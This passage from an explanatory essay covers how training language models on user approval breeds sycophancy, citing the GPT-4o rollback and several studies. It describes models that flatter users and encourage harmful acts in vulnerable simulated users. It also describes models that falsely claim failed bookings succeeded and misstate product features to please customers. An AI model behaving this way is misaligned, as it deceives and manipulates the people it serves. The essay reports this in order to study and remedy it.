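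The comment may also be a poor guide to why Paul clicked. He wrote it after reading the story, so he might have opened the page out of curiosity and become suspicious when he reached the paragraph about the tests. In that case, a model that correctly inferred his suspicion from the comment would be wrong to treat it as his reason for clicking.

Most importantly, this method works only for people who write something. If Paul had written nothing, the model would have had only his click and the headline as evidence.

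## Language models trained on user approval

Paul may write pages to an assistant such as ChatGPT, which gives its language model far more evidence of what he believes and wants than a click log would. But the model's developer may then train it further on a signal that carries about as little information as a click, such as whether he pressed thumbs up or thumbs down.

### From ratings to a reward

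Suppose Paul asks an assistant whether his letter accusing the mayor of poisoning the town is ready to send. One possible answer points out that the letter contains no evidence. Another calls it brave and urges him to send it today. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers like these and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the choices as well as possible:

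chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.405 higher. It can then score millions of answers that nobody has rated.

In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a computer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a constant β that sets its strength. The best trade-off between score and penalty is:

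new odds of an answer = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)

Suppose the original model flattered Paul 20 per cent of the time (odds of 0.25) and β is 0.1. The new odds are 0.25 × e^4.05, or about 14.4, so the trained model flatters him 94 per cent of the time, even though four raters in ten preferred the honest answer. The ratings also don't record why the other six chose flattery, which may have been because they liked the friendly tone or because they dislike mayors.

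### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal, as with Facebook's points for reactions. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy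 in check".

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives the honest answer about Paul's letter 1 point and the flattering one 0, while the thumbs signal does the reverse. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.2. If the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4, though neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. OpenAI says only that it "likely" amplified the shift.

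OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch generally looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

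About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the rollout began on Thursday 24 April. It finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers test some models early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if trial users liked the model. Neither account reports how well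 these changes worked.

### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users approving of answers that flatter them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied social sycophancy, their term for a model affirming the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you".

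In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The researchers set the AI either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. When people wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those given disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given endorsing ones.

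People nonetheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A thumbs-up from one of them would look the same as one from someone who had received fair advice.

The study had no neutral version of the AI because, according to the paper, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, some of the difference may have come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves.

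Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Every post had the same verdict, so any disagreement with the community counted as siding with the writer, even an honest difference of opinion. The flattery could also be hard to spot. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

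After a letter in *Science* questioned the comparison with people, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect. Users treat an assistant as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The 49 per cent figure therefore depends on whom we think an assistant should resemble. This doesn't affect the experiments, which compare two versions of an AI.

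### Singling out the users who can be influenced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. They adjusted the model directly from these labels, without a separate reward model, then repeated the process with new conversations.

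There were four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave positive feedback if it encouraged them. In another, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The other two involved advice on risky decisions and questions about politics.

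Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it suggested that the user might not want to travel after all. The simulated users were much easier to please than most real people, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice.

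Training on user approval favours a model that adapts its answers to what each user rewards. Suppose 100 people use the chatbot, and two of them press thumbs up only for encouragement, while the rest press it only for good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs up, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100.

To target susceptible users, the model needs information about them. In the main experiment, descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, which made them easy to identify. But Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target users when the descriptions didn't include this information. Since it gave two otherwise similar users different advice, it must have represented some difference between them. It used that difference to gain approval, whereas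 a good therapist would have used it to take more care with the dependent user.

When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it isn't reliable evidence of an intention to manipulate. The experiment also included no real users. It shows what this kind of training can produce if a few people reward bad advice, but not how often that happens in commercial products.

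### Having the right answer and giving another

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to say something else, whereas a bullshitter says whatever works, true or false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this distinction into a number:

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

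Here r is the correlation between a model's belief that each statement is true, measured from 0 to 1, and its claim, which counts as 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The vertical bars mean that the calculation ignores the sign of r. In an invented example, three assistants have the same beliefs about four statements but claim different things:

| Assistant | Belief 0.9 | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.3 | Belief 0.1 | r | Index |
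|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Asserts | Asserts | Denies | Denies | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lying | Denies | Denies | Asserts | Asserts | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent | Asserts | Denies | Denies | Asserts | 0 | 1 |

The honest assistant and the liar both have a low index because what they claim depends on what they believe.

To measure a model's belief, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the same fact and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. This measure relies on the model's outputs rather than on a truth direction found in its internal activity. Some critics also deny that language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that they only need to know how a model represents the facts and what it is trying to achieve.

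The researchers tested models in a simulated shop, where an assistant saw a product's details and the customer saw only the price. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the cheapest product either had it, lacked it or came with no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

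| Product details | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase, and the bullshit index rose by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the model had mainly stopped reporting what it had read, rather than become confused about the products. It wasn't completely indifferent to the truth, because it still claimed a feature more often when the product had it.

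Paltering means saying something true to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. RLHF also nearly doubled the damage that paltering did to the outcome of customers' purchases. Checking each sentence against the facts wouldn't catch paltering, since every sentence could be true.

This result counts against both sides of the original argument. The customer's rating didn't prevent the model from representing the correct information, but the model still didn't tell the customer, because training rewarded a satisfied customer.

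### Learning what an audience thinks

A fuller record of why people approved might help. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, another small language model. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each text, explained what they thought of them and chose one.

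One method trained the models to imitate the winning versions. A second method, called text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's explanations, and it produced these results. Each win rate compares a trained model with the same model before training. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
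| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one of these posts, Qwen or Llama reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though the source article gave at least 78. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons El and Zou summarised, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where it won more often and spread less disinformation.

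Models trained with text feedback won slightly more often on average than models trained by imitation alone, but the two methods had similar overall effects on harmful content. Knowing more about why an audience approved did not make the models more honest, because they were still trained to win.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, but the rate rose from fewer than 2 posts in 100 to fewer than 5. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the rise comes from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This supports the sales result but doesn't test whether real audiences would reward the same falsehoods.

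### Changing what earns the reward

One way to avoid rewarding flattery is to ask for the rating later. A customer who is told that a camera has the feature they want will be pleased, but may be less pleased when the camera arrives without it. In an earlier paper on the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues simulated what would happen after the purchase and showed this to raters before asking for a rating. They reported that models trained this way helped users reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings. Paul could similarly rate the advice about his letter a month after sending it.

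Another remedy is to train a model on examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), and after a little training their models followed users' opinions less often. The method works best when the developer knows the right answer, as with arithmetic but not with most quarrels between couples.

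Williams and colleagues tested two other remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they didn't reduce harmful behaviour much, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. The other was to have another language model filter out conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Ordinary tests for sycophancy often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

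Some remedies are applied after training. OpenAI said that changing GPT-4o's system prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback, but it gave no measurements. Subtracting the "loving" vector from Claude's activity made it less sycophantic, but also harsher. Cheng and colleagues found that neither a less human-like tone nor a label identifying the adviser as an AI reduced the effect of sycophantic replies on people's judgement of themselves, though the label did lower their trust in the advice.

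Cheng and colleagues recommend testing models for sycophancy before release and training them for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. They doubt that market forces will be enough. In a letter about their study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University described sycophancy as a "predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026).

OpenAI has promised to reward long-term satisfaction, but that is hard to measure. YouTube has long tried to look beyond clicks in the same way. The easiest long-term measure is whether people come back. But people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to the AI that had endorsed them. If they did as they said, a model trained to bring people back would still learn to take their side. A better measure would be whether Paul's letter got the test results published, or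 whether the couple made up, but an assistant usually doesn't find out.
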